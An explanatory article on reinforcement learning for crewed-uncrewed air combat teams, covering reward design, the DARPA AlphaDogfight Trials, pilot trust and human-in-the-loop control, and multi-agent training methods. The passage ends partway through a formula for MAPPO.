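# Reinforcement learning in manned-unmanned air combat teams, and the explanations and trust it needs

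## What is a manned-unmanned air team, and what is reinforcement learning?

A manned-unmanned team is one or more crewed aircraft working with uncrewed aircraft on a shared mission. A newer name is crewed-uncrewed teaming. A pilot in a crewed aircraft gives the orders, and software aboard each uncrewed aircraft flies it. In some test aircraft, that software is trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to earn a higher total score over time. Engineers call the trained program an agent.

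Teams like this already fly in tests. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril builds for the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The pilot did not steer the second jet. *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* (Tom's Hardware) pointed out that flying another jet by hand is next to impossible for fighter pilots, who already have to fly their own aircraft, manage sensors, assess threats and release weapons. Instead, the pilot names a task and the software turns it into manoeuvres.

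### One mission

Suppose a fighter pilot is guarding a stretch of airspace and suspects that an opponent is approaching. The pilot orders two uncrewed aircraft to fly ahead, find the opponent and engage. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a similar test, which General Atomics announced in February 2026. An F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed MQ-20 to change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated engagements.

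The first uncrewed aircraft switches on its radar and picks up a faint return 70 km away. Before a missile is launched, a person or a machine has to locate the contact, follow it long enough to have a steady track, identify whose aircraft it is, and decide whether to attack and which aircraft should shoot. After the launch, they have to check whether the missile hit. The US military summarizes this process, commonly called the kill chain, as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Mistakes in early steps carry into later ones, so a team that misidentifies an airliner as an enemy aircraft could shoot it down even if it performs every later step correctly.

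At 70 km the fight is beyond visual range (BVR), so the aircraft are out of sight of each other and fight using radar and missiles. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, put the limit of sight at roughly 12 km on a clear day, depending on the size of the other aircraft. The important choices in BVR combat are when to use the radar, when to fire, and how to turn to break an opponent's radar lock or make an incoming missile run out of energy. If both sides survive and keep closing, the fight moves within visual range and may become a dogfight. A dogfight is mostly a geometry problem in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other without overshooting, trading height for speed or speed for height.

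BVR combat first appeared on a large scale in the Vietnam War and has gradually become the main kind of air combat, but research on learning agents has not made the same shift. Gorton and colleagues found that dogfights were the most common learning task in the studies they surveyed, and they recommended more work on BVR. So an agent's record in dogfights is weaker evidence of how it would perform in the mission above than it may seem.

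### Reward, return and value

The second uncrewed aircraft has kept its radar off and is waiting to one side. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the position, speed, fuel and missiles of every aircraft. Its *observation* is the part of the state that its sensors and datalinks deliver. The opponent's remaining fuel, for example, is part of the state but not the observation. An *action* is something the agent can do at a given moment, such as turn, climb, switch on the radar or fire. The *reward* is the number that scores each step during training, and the *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action.

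Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. The agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The process is partially observable when the agent cannot see the whole state, which is nearly always the case in air combat. Several designs in Gorton and colleagues' survey therefore give the agent observations from the last few moments as well as the current one.

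An agent that simply grabbed the largest reward at each step would fight badly, because good tactics often cost something at first. What RL maximises is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth.

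The waiting aircraft can take one of two courses, each with three steps (rewards in parentheses). It can swing wide, which takes extra time (−1), hold its position on the opponent's flank (0), and score a hit from there (+10). Or it can fly straight in, which gives it an early radar lock (+2) and a closer range (+1), but then an opposing missile destroys it (−10).

| Course | Rewards | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0.1 |
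|---|---|---|---|
| Swing wide | −1, 0, +10 | −1 + 0 + 8.1 = 7.1 | −1 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.9 |
| Straight in | +2, +1, −10 | 2 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −5.2 | 2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 2.0 |

With the higher discount factor, the flanking course scores much better. With the lower one, the agent learns to fly straight at the missile because a loss two steps away hardly counts. Only this training setting differs between the two columns; the aircraft and the opponent are the same.

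Real fights are uncertain, so the agent needs an average return. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. Suppose the policy is to swing wide, which ends in a hit 80% of the time (a return of 7.1) and in the loss of the aircraft the other 20% (rewards of −1, 0 and −10, for a return of −9.1). The state's value is then 0.8 × 7.1 − 0.2 × 9.1, or about 3.9. The *action-value*, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

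The agent starts out knowing none of these values and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, one of the methods in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), does it by small corrections:

$$\text{change in } Q(s,a) = \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q(s,a)\bigr), \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

Here $y$ is a new estimate of the action's value, which combines the reward just received with the value of the best action $b$ in the next state.

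Suppose the current estimate for swinging wide is 4. The agent tries it, receives a reward of −1, and lands in a state whose best action has an estimated value of 9. This gives a new estimate of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, which is 3.1 higher than the old one. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that gap, to 4.31. Training repeats this kind of correction many times over many simulated fights. The agent sometimes tries an action that looks poor, in case it turns out better than expected.

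People write the reward in all this, and they choose $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. Nobody writes "swing wide".

### Scripts and learned policies

The older way to make a simulated or uncrewed aircraft fight is to write the tactics by hand. Developers interview pilots, build a model of what the pilots tell them, and turn the model into rules. Gorton and colleagues call this laborious and warn that knowledge is lost between the interview and the code. The resulting rules are readable, though. One example they give is a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of conditions and actions, for intercepting another aircraft from behind. The tree matches the other aircraft's speed and altitude while steering through a series of subgoals until the final turn in behind it. Another example is a rule that tells the aircraft to jink, or make a sudden evasive turn, if an enemy is in pursuit and close. When an aircraft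 with that rule jinks, an engineer can find the line of code responsible and the condition that triggered it.

A learned policy is usually a neural network, as it was in three-quarters of the studies in the survey. A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on. Training adjusts the weights. Several of the air combat studies used two hidden layers of 256 units. With 30 observations as input and four outputs, such a network has 74,240 connection weights. An engineer can print every weight, redo the arithmetic by hand and get exactly the turn that the aircraft made, but the printout has no entry for "enemy in pursuit". If the network represents pursuit at all, the pattern is spread across thousands of weights that also serve other purposes. Gorton and colleagues call the rationale "implicit".

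A script with thousands of interacting rules can confuse even the people who wrote it, while some learned policies are easy to read. In dynamic scripting, for example, people write a set of if-then rules, and RL only adjusts how likely each one is to enter the script for the next fight, so people can still read the learned policy. Learned behaviour can also be familiar. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes agents that trained on a reward for the whole team and developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. But pilots who recognise a tactic may still not know when the agent will use it. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that deep RL (RL with large neural networks) is both appealing and dangerous because a system that plays millions of simulated games can find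 moves no human would consider, and so people may be unable to explain or predict what it does.

An autonomous aircraft that receives the order "patrol here" and works out its own path may be following scripted rules, a trained network or a mixture of the two. The F-22 tests are therefore evidence that a pilot can direct an autonomous aircraft from the cockpit, but on their own they are not evidence about RL.

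### Explanation, trust and control

An *explanation* is information about why an agent chose an action, in a form a person can use, such as a symbol on the pilot's display marking the threat the aircraft is avoiding. A policy is *interpretable* if a person can follow how it works by looking at it, as with the intercept tree. When nobody can interpret a network, other software may still produce explanations of its choices after the fact, but those explanations can be wrong. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what produced the choice.

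Authors define explainability and interpretability differently. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, use "model explainability" for both interpretable models and after-the-fact methods, and keep "explanation" for what reaches the user. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a study with working controllers, a display of the aircraft that the agent treated as relevant was enough for explainability. Interpretability depended on whether a controller could connect those aircraft with the clearances, or flight instructions, that the agent then issued.

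*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on an agent when the outcome is uncertain and failure would do harm. *Trustworthiness* is the agent's quality of deserving that reliance. Pilots can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) builds on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that everyday talk of trust covers four qualities: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust and the last two make up moral trust. Wood gives the example of a weapon that finds and hits enemy vehicles every time but takes no account of the civilians beside them. It scores perfectly on performance, and a single "trustworthiness" rating would hide its disregard for civilians.

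*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the agent is in the current situation. For example, an agent's intercepts might succeed 95 times in 100 with a clean radar picture and 60 times in 100 under jamming. A pilot who always trusts it at 80% is about right on average, but trusts it too little when the radar is clean and too much under jamming. The controllers in the air traffic study came closer to calibration. They checked whether the agent had identified the right aircraft and whether its plan was good, often judged that it fell short of good controlling, and trusted it accordingly. Air traffic control allows more time for such checks than a missile fight does. Trust also changes with experience, and Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, criticise models that treat it as fixed.

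*Over-reliance* means going along with the agent when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means overriding or ignoring it when it is right. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is a feeling, and under pressure the two can differ. A pilot with no time to check may follow an agent he or she does not trust at all. Complacency, a failure to keep checking, is a common cause of over-reliance. Another is losing track of the situation after watching passively for too long, because a pilot who no longer knows where everyone is cannot notice a bad choice.

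How much damage a machine's bad choice can do depends on when a person can intervene. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot take a given step until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. One aircraft can work under both arrangements for different steps. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a YFQ-44A firing a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The decision to release a weapon stays with a human operator, so a person is in the loop for that step. The aircraft then runs the firing sequence autonomously, within limits the pilot has set.

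In the earlier example, the pilot's second uncrewed aircraft has just turned away from the opponent. The turn may be the start of a flanking course that ends in a hit, or it may be an error in a situation that the training never covered, and the two look the same from the cockpit. The pilot has a few seconds to let the aircraft continue or call it back, and nobody wrote down the reasons for its choice. An explanation might help, but the pilot may not have the attention to read it. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, said in December 2026 that the mental load was already "literally overwhelming" operators, and that fighting with uncrewed aircraft at speed would have to come down to fairly simple decisions (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Proposals for the number of uncrewed aircraft per crewed fighter have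 ranged from three to eight. Wood and colleagues expect that as the machines speed up, commanders may also come to see the human as the bottleneck and give the pilot less say.

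## How does a learning agent come to fly and fight one aircraft?

PHANG-MAN is a learned agent that flies a simulated F-16 in dogfights against a single opponent. Engineers at Lockheed Martin built it for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran in 2019 and 2020. The agent came second and beat a human pilot in all five of their fights. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) published its reward formulas, training settings and test scores, along with their best guess at why it lost the final.

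### The simulator and the controls

The fights took place in JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates the forces on an aircraft and its resulting motion along and around three axes. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the contest for DARPA, adapted it to simulate two F-16s at once.

The agent PHANG-MAN received an observation and returned four numbers 50 times per simulated second. These set the ailerons, which roll the aircraft; the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down; the rudder, which swings the nose sideways; and the throttle. A fight could last 300 seconds, or 15,000 decisions. In many earlier studies, the agent only chose among ready-made manoeuvres, such as a climb or a turn. PHANG-MAN set the controls directly, so it had to learn to keep an F-16 in the air before it could learn to fight.

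The agent observes its own altitude, attitude, speed, acceleration and control positions. It also observes the opponent's altitude, attitude and speed, and the distance and angles between the two aircraft. For many of these quantities, it also receives the change over the last ten steps. Every value is exact because the simulator adds no sensor noise. The simulator also provided the damage each aircraft had taken, but the team left this out of the observations, which probably hurt the agent in the final.

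### A reward too rare to learn from

The contest had no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone, 2 degrees wide, that extended from the aircraft's nose. With $d$ as the distance in feet, the damage per second was

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000,$$

and zero at any other distance. At 500 feet this gives 2500/2500 = 1, at 1,000 feet 0.8, and at 2,500 feet 0.2. An aircraft therefore has to hold its aim five times as long at 2,500 feet as at 500 to do the same harm. An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero, either through such hits or because the opponent dropped below 1,000 feet, a minimum altitude that pilots call the hard deck.

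The simulator's own reward counted only damage dealt, which is a fair measure of success but gives an untrained agent very little to learn from. At 1,000 feet the cone is about 35 feet across. A nose pointed in a random direction has the opponent in its cone about once in 13,000 times, and the range must also be right to do damage. An untrained agent moves its controls more or less at random and usually crashes long before that happens. If every reward is zero and every estimated value starts at zero, the corrections that drive learning are zero too. Pope and colleagues warn that such an agent may never receive a signal at all.

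### Shaping the reward

Their remedy was *reward shaping*, which adds smaller, more frequent rewards for things that usually lead to success. Fighter pilots helped choose these rewards, most of which depend on two angles. The *track angle* is how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent, and the *adverse angle* is how far the agent is from the spot directly behind the opponent's tail. When both are zero, the agent is behind its opponent and aiming at it.

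These are the main terms for one of PHANG-MAN's policies. The agent collects their sum at every step.

| Term | What it encourages | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Getting behind the opponent and pointing at it | +1 directly behind and on target; +0.5 directly behind but pointing 90° away; −1 anywhere well ahead of the opponent's wings |
| Closure | Closing in from behind, but gently near the end | At 500 feet per second: about +0.5 from 2,900 feet away, +0.02 from 1,000 feet |
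| Own shots | Holding the opponent within 1° of the nose | About +3 over most of the gun's range |
| Enemy shots | Staying out of the opponent's sights | About −3, fading out beyond roughly 4,100 feet |
| Minimum altitude | Staying clear of the hard deck | −2 at 1,300 feet, −4 at 1,000 feet |

A further penalty discourages the agent from coming so close behind its opponent that it overshoots. Some of the terms include a safety margin. The altitude penalty begins 300 feet above the hard deck, and the penalty for enemy shots applies well beyond 3,000 feet, the maximum range at which the opponent can do damage.

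The team changed these terms to produce three styles of fighting, each in a separate network. The *Control Zone* policy, which uses all the terms above, learned to move gradually into the region behind an aircraft from which the pursuer can answer any defensive move. Pilots call this region the control zone.

For the *Aggressive Shooter* and the *Conservative Shooter*, the team replaced the position term with a simple penalty for pointing away from the opponent. When two aircraft meet head-on, each in the other's sights, the Control Zone rewards give the agent −1 for position, +3 for its own shot and −3 for the opponent's, a total of −1. Without the position term, the agent roughly breaks even, so it has no reason to avoid the encounter. Both shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

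The two shooters differ in how they value distance. The Conservative Shooter gets the same reward for a hit at any range and avoids enemy fire equally at all ranges, so it holds an attacking position even when the hits are weak. For the Aggressive Shooter, the weight on its own hits doubles as the range closes from 2,900 feet to 1,000. It takes the shots that do the most damage and leaves itself more open to a counter-move. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the policies, and the team adjusted the formulas until the behaviour looked right.

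The shooters' training fights usually began with one aircraft already in the other's sights, and the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten so that the shooting would last longer and supply more examples to learn from.

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), APL's account of the contest, describes two problems with shaping. It often rewards behaviour the designers never intended, and it limits how good the agent can become because the designers have already specified part of the solution. The Control Zone rewards illustrate the second problem, since they discourage the head-on attack that won the contest. For its own agents, APL preferred *curriculum learning*, in which the agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves to harder ones. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat*,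 began training with a shaped reward and shifted gradually to the true one. Their agent won about 67% of its fights against agents trained on only one of the two rewards. However, their aircraft was much simpler than an F-16 in JSBSim, and its throttle was fixed at full.

### Soft actor-critic

Even with frequent rewards, an agent has to try enough different actions to find the good ones. PHANG-MAN learned with *soft actor-critic*, a method that adds a bonus for varied behaviour. The *actor* is the policy network. The *critic* is a second network that estimates the action-value $Q(s,a)$. Training looks for the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest total of reward and bonus:

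$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t)) \,\right]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its choices are. A policy that always breaks left in a given state has an entropy of 0 there, and one that breaks left or right with equal probability has an entropy of about 0.69. The weight $\alpha$ is called the temperature and is different from the learning rate $\alpha$ in Q-learning. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the discount factor that the algorithm uses.

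The critic learns by a correction much like the one in Q-learning, except that the value of the next state includes the entropy bonus. The actor then shifts its probabilities towards actions with high estimates. In the ideal case, each action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$.

At a given temperature, the agent experiments less as the difference in value between its options grows. Suppose the temperature is 0.1, breaking left is worth 7.1 and breaking right is worth 7.0. The agent is then $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times as likely to break left as right, so it breaks left 73% of the time and still gathers experience of breaking right. If breaking right is worth only 6.1, the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the agent almost always breaks left.

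The team stored up to five million past experiences and trained the networks on samples from them, so the agent could learn from a rare successful shot many times. Each of the three policies had a single hidden layer of 12,288 units, compared with the 256 units per layer that are common in the field. Training a policy to its best performance took up to a month on a machine with 64 processors and eight graphics chips.

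### Switching among three policies

None of the three policies was best in every situation. The Aggressive Shooter did better when a fight began head-on, and the Control Zone policy did better from a neutral start, where manoeuvring for position mattered more. The team therefore trained a fourth network, the *policy selector*, which picks one of the three ten times a second. The chosen policy makes the next five control decisions. Researchers call this hierarchical reinforcement learning.

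The team froze the three policies before training the selector. Otherwise, the value of each policy would have kept changing while the selector was learning it. The selector's reward was close to the contest's scoring, with large terms for shots given and received and small terms for pointing and altitude.

The selector also gives more weight to later rewards because it makes decisions less often. All the networks used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward five seconds away keeps 8% of its weight at the fast policies' 50 decisions a second and 61% at the selector's ten. The fast policies can learn to hold a turn or a firing solution, while the selector can learn to approach patiently when that will help later in the fight.

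Pope and colleagues tested each version of the agent in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents. The first version had two policies to choose from, and it won 157 fights and lost 105. The version they entered in the final had three policies, and it won 191, lost 57 and drew the rest. In a later version, they removed the pointing and altitude terms from the selector's reward, and the margin of wins over losses was 91, compared with 134 for the version in the final. Two versions that restored those terms had margins of 119 and 126, although the team had also changed the starting positions. All three opponents were Lockheed's own agents, which the team chose because they resembled rivals' earlier entries, so the scores are a better measure of progress between versions than of the agent's overall strength.

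The hierarchy also makes the agent slightly easier to interpret, because an engineer can see which of three style it is using at any moment. The reward is a sum of named terms, so a critic could estimate each term separately, a technique called reward decomposition. Neither shows how 12,288 units turned an observation into a particular stick movement.

### A changing pool of opponents

An agent that trains against one opponent learns that opponent's habits. PHANG-MAN began with easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added tougher opponents, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, its separate policies, and imitations of other teams' agents. The final pool held 30 opponents besides the current agent. The training program tracked the last 100 fights against each opponent and scheduled more fights against those the agent struggled against. Each opponent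 made up between 0.2% and 11.7% of the schedule, which kept the agent from forgetting easy opponents or spending all its time on a hard one.

APL trained its own best agent in a similar way. Each new version fought a library of older ones and joined the library when it won often enough. APL ranked the versions with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and chose stronger opponents more often.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

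DARPA held the trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a programme that later flew learned agents in a modified F-16, the X-62A. Eight teams took part, from large defence contractors to a four-person firm. At the first trial, in November 2019, their agents could barely fly. By the second, in January 2020, the leading agents were performing manoeuvres that pilots recognised.

The final event took place online on 18–20 August 2020. The teams fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the top four played a knockout on the third. Each knockout match had 20 fights from neutral starting positions, and DeMay and colleagues give the scores in kills. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2 in one semi-final, and Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the other. Heron won the final match 16–4 against Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN.

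Heron's agent, Falco, also learned by reinforcement learning. According to *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the contest, Falco trained for about five weeks on at least four billion examples, in a league with 102 other agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Falco attacked head-on from the first pass and aimed extremely well.

In most of the fights that PHANG-MAN lost, it was destroyed in that first exchange while Falco survived with a little health left. When PHANG-MAN survived the exchange, it usually gained the better position. Pope and colleagues noticed that it tended to break off its attack at about 800 feet to set up the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. Under the scoring formula, breaking off early reduces the damage an aircraft can do. If two aircraft fly straight at each other and close at 1,500 feet per second, they cross the firing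 zone in 1.7 seconds, and an aircraft with perfect aim throughout does 0.83 of damage. One that breaks off at 800 feet does 0.65, or 23% less, which could easily decide a fight that both aircraft nearly lose.

The team suspects that the agent learned to stop shooting too early because of the tenfold health in training, which had given it more practice at shooting. With that much health, a single pass could hardly ever destroy an opponent, so a good position for the next pass was worth more than a few last hits. The agent also could not observe its opponent's health, so it could not tell when one more moment of fire would finish the fight.

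Ben Bell, who led Falco's development, had a different explanation. He told Aviation Week that Falco flew more smoothly because it made about ten control decisions a second, while many rivals made 50. He said this helped Falco keep its target in the cone, while Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, slipped off for fractions of a second. But Pope and colleagues counted 7% more scoring shots for PHANG-MAN than for Falco, from farther away on average. If unsteady aim had been the main problem, PHANG-MAN should have had fewer. Neither team reported an experiment that would settle the question.

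Falco then beat a human pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He lasted longer in each round but never hit Falco. In the fifth fight he took the combat down towards the hard deck, but Falco did not fly through it, as Heron's earlier agents had in almost half of their defensive situations. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, by taking shots from the front and side and exploiting the pilot's positional mistakes.

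Five fights are a small sample, since an agent that wins only 55% of its fights would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. The way Falco won is stronger evidence than the score, because the pilot knew what to expect by the second fight, changed his tactics, and still could not land a hit.

### What the contest left out

Both agents knew exactly where the opponent was at every moment, which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's unrealistic features. When victory depends on holding the nose within 1 degree of a target, a sensor error of that size would spoil the aim.

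There were no missiles, and the gun was modeled as a geometric cone, so no agent had to time its shots or aim ahead of a moving target. Bell said learning to use a trigger would have been hard because useful examples are so rare. The human pilot sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and did not feel the forces of a tight turn, which must have made his job easier.

The omission of peacetime training rules is the hardest to judge. In training, US pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire the gun from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which excludes head-on shots. The agents had no such rules, and Col. Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, said that both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Banger argued that years of following the rules build habits, and that the agent exploited his.

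Falco won by taking head-on shots, which safety rules bar pilots from practising. Those rules exist to prevent accidents in training, and an enemy would not follow them. Banger said that in combat he would "love" an autonomous aircraft to take the head-on shot for him. The result is good evidence that a learned agent can aim and manoeuvre better than an expert when it has perfect information, but it shows little about how the agent would fight if it had to find its opponent first. Even DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes Javorsek calling the contest a "limited environment".

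### A difference of one in a million

While preparing for the contest, Pope and colleagues found that the same agent could win a fight on one computer and lose it on another. When they ran identical networks on two kinds of graphics processor, with the same inputs and software, the outputs differed by about 0.000001.

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. The team thinks the two processors rounded differently but did not confirm it. The difference is far too small to matter in a single decision, but it slightly changes the aircraft's position, and therefore the next observation, 50 times a second. The two flights drift apart, and eventually an opponent falls just inside the cone in one and just outside it in the other.

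To solve this, the team cut every number in the observation to six decimal places and every control output to two, and trained the policies that way from the start. Outputs of 0.4731562 on one processor and 0.4731571 on the other both become 0.47. Some mismatches remain, since 0.4799999 and 0.4800001 still become 0.47 and 0.48, but such cases are rare. Cutting the numbers did not seem to weaken the agent. The two versions that did so throughout had 116 and 134 more wins than losses, compared with 111 for the last version that did not.

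This makes such an agent harder to test or investigate, because engineers who replay a fight on different hardware may see it unfold differently. A test result also applies only to the network running on a particular processor, so a change of chip could be a reason to test again.

### Newer methods

Much of the research that builds on this work addresses its weak points, such as the crash penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent flies into the ground, and if it is too large, the agent avoids fighting. Lu and Chen, in *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replaced the penalty with a limit on how often the agent may crash or overstress its aircraft during training. With a limit of zero, the agent became passive and drew many of its fights. A limit of 0.2 gave the best ratio of kills to losses.

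Lu and Chen's agent also learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practises partly inside those predictions, which saves simulator time. After its main training, the agent could adapt to an unfamiliar opponent with about three hours of simulated flying. However, it may learn from predictions that are wrong. A standard version of the method grew more overconfident as its model improved on the usual measure, apparently because the model was weakest at predicting dangerous moments. A separate learned controller still turns the agent's coarse commands for roll, pitch and speed into movements of the controls, although Lu and Chen present the agent as a single policy that needs no hierarchy.

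Greco (2026), in *ACE*, still used shaped rewards to train F-16 agents in JSBSim, entirely by self-play and without a curriculum or human examples. Rewards shaped for each aircraft worked better than a scheme in which one side's gain was always the other's loss. But the two sides did not improve together. In ten test fights, one landed an average of 15 shots and the other 1.7. Greco found that results depended heavily on the rewards, the starting positions and the opponents.

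The simulated fights are becoming more realistic. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), each simulated F-16 carries a gun, five short-range missiles and five defensive countermeasures, so the agent has to learn when to use them. A missile works only if the aircraft keeps its lock on the target after firing. *BVR Sim* (2026) provides an open simulator for training different types of aircraft to fight beyond visual range.

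A few teams have also tested learned policies for one aircraft in real flight. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a real aircraft flew 14 engagements against virtual targets, six stationary and eight moving. The researchers had switched to virtual targets because a real one was hard to keep in view, and when an attempt failed they could not tell whether the policy or the vision system was at fault. Against the stationary targets, the policy flew much as it had in simulation until the moment of interception. Training engagements ended at that point, but the real flights continued, so the aircraft flew through the target and, in several flights, turned aggressively to find it again.

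## How do agents learn to fight as a team, and with a human in it?

PHANG-MAN fought one opponent and had no teammates. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn at once in the same simulated fight, which makes several things harder.

One difficulty is how quickly the number of joint choices grows with the size of the team. If each aircraft chooses among ten actions, two aircraft have 100 joint choices and ten have ten billion. Each aircraft also sees only part of the battle, often a different part from its teammates.

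A subtler problem is that an agent's experience becomes outdated as its teammate learns. Suppose attacking is worth +10 to an agent when its wingman covers it and −10 when the wingman does not. If the wingman covers it in 90% of fights, attacking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average. If the wingman then learns to chase its own targets and covers the agent in only 40% of fights, the average falls to −2, even though the agent, its aircraft and the opponent are the same as before. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*.

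Rewards also come late. In one test in *BVR Sim*, a simulated missile took 28 seconds to hit a target 16 nautical miles (30 km) away. At one decision every 0.4 seconds, each aircraft makes 70 decisions between launch and hit, and any of them might have determined the result. The *credit assignment* problem is working out how much each aircraft and each decision contributed to that result.

### The decision problem

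The usual mathematical description is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, use it for fights between pairs of aircraft and write it as

$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{O}^i\}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, P, O, \{r^i\}, \gamma \rangle$$

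$\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of possible states of the whole battle. Agent $i$ receives an observation from $\mathcal{O}^i$ and picks an action from $\mathcal{A}^i$. The function $O$ determines what each agent observes. $P$ gives the probability of each next state after the *joint action*, the combined actions of all agents. Agent $i$ receives the reward $r^i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the strict version, all agents receive the same reward. When their rewards differ, the model is called a partially observable Markov game, which is the more general term.

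"Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own observation alone. The probability of a joint action $\mathbf{a}$ is therefore a product of separate choices:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \prod_i \pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$$

This independence makes it harder to coordinate. Suppose two uncrewed aircraft have the same target, one missile is enough, and neither can tell what the other will do. If each fires with a probability of one half, exactly one missile is fired in half of the fights, two in a quarter, and none in the remaining quarter. That is the best they can do if both use the same probability. But a rule such as "the aircraft on the left shoots" works every time. Agents that train together often settle on such rules without being given them, which helps the team but causes trouble when a teammate that didn't train with them joins.

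### Shared information in training, separate decisions in flight

A simulator holds the full state of the battle, which engineers can use during training. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the critic, which estimates values, receives information about every aircraft, while the actor, which chooses actions, receives only its own aircraft's observation. After training, the aircraft flies with the actor alone, so it does not depend on a link to a central computer.

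This helps when a teammate's behavior changes. If the wingman turns away, a critic that receives data on the wingman can immediately lower its estimate of the value of attacking. A critic with data from only one aircraft would have to treat the resulting loss as random.

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) compared this scheme with its two main alternatives in simulated three-against-three fights. A single network that controlled the whole team did worse in both training and tests. Fully separate agents trained about as well as those with a shared critic but did worse in tests. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic, because aircraft of the same type also shared one network in the shared-critic scheme, so each network learned from more experience.

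### MAPPO

*Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation*, or MAPPO, is a common algorithm for this kind of training. The agents fly a batch of fights with their current policy. For each action, the algorithm then estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better things went than the critic expected:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

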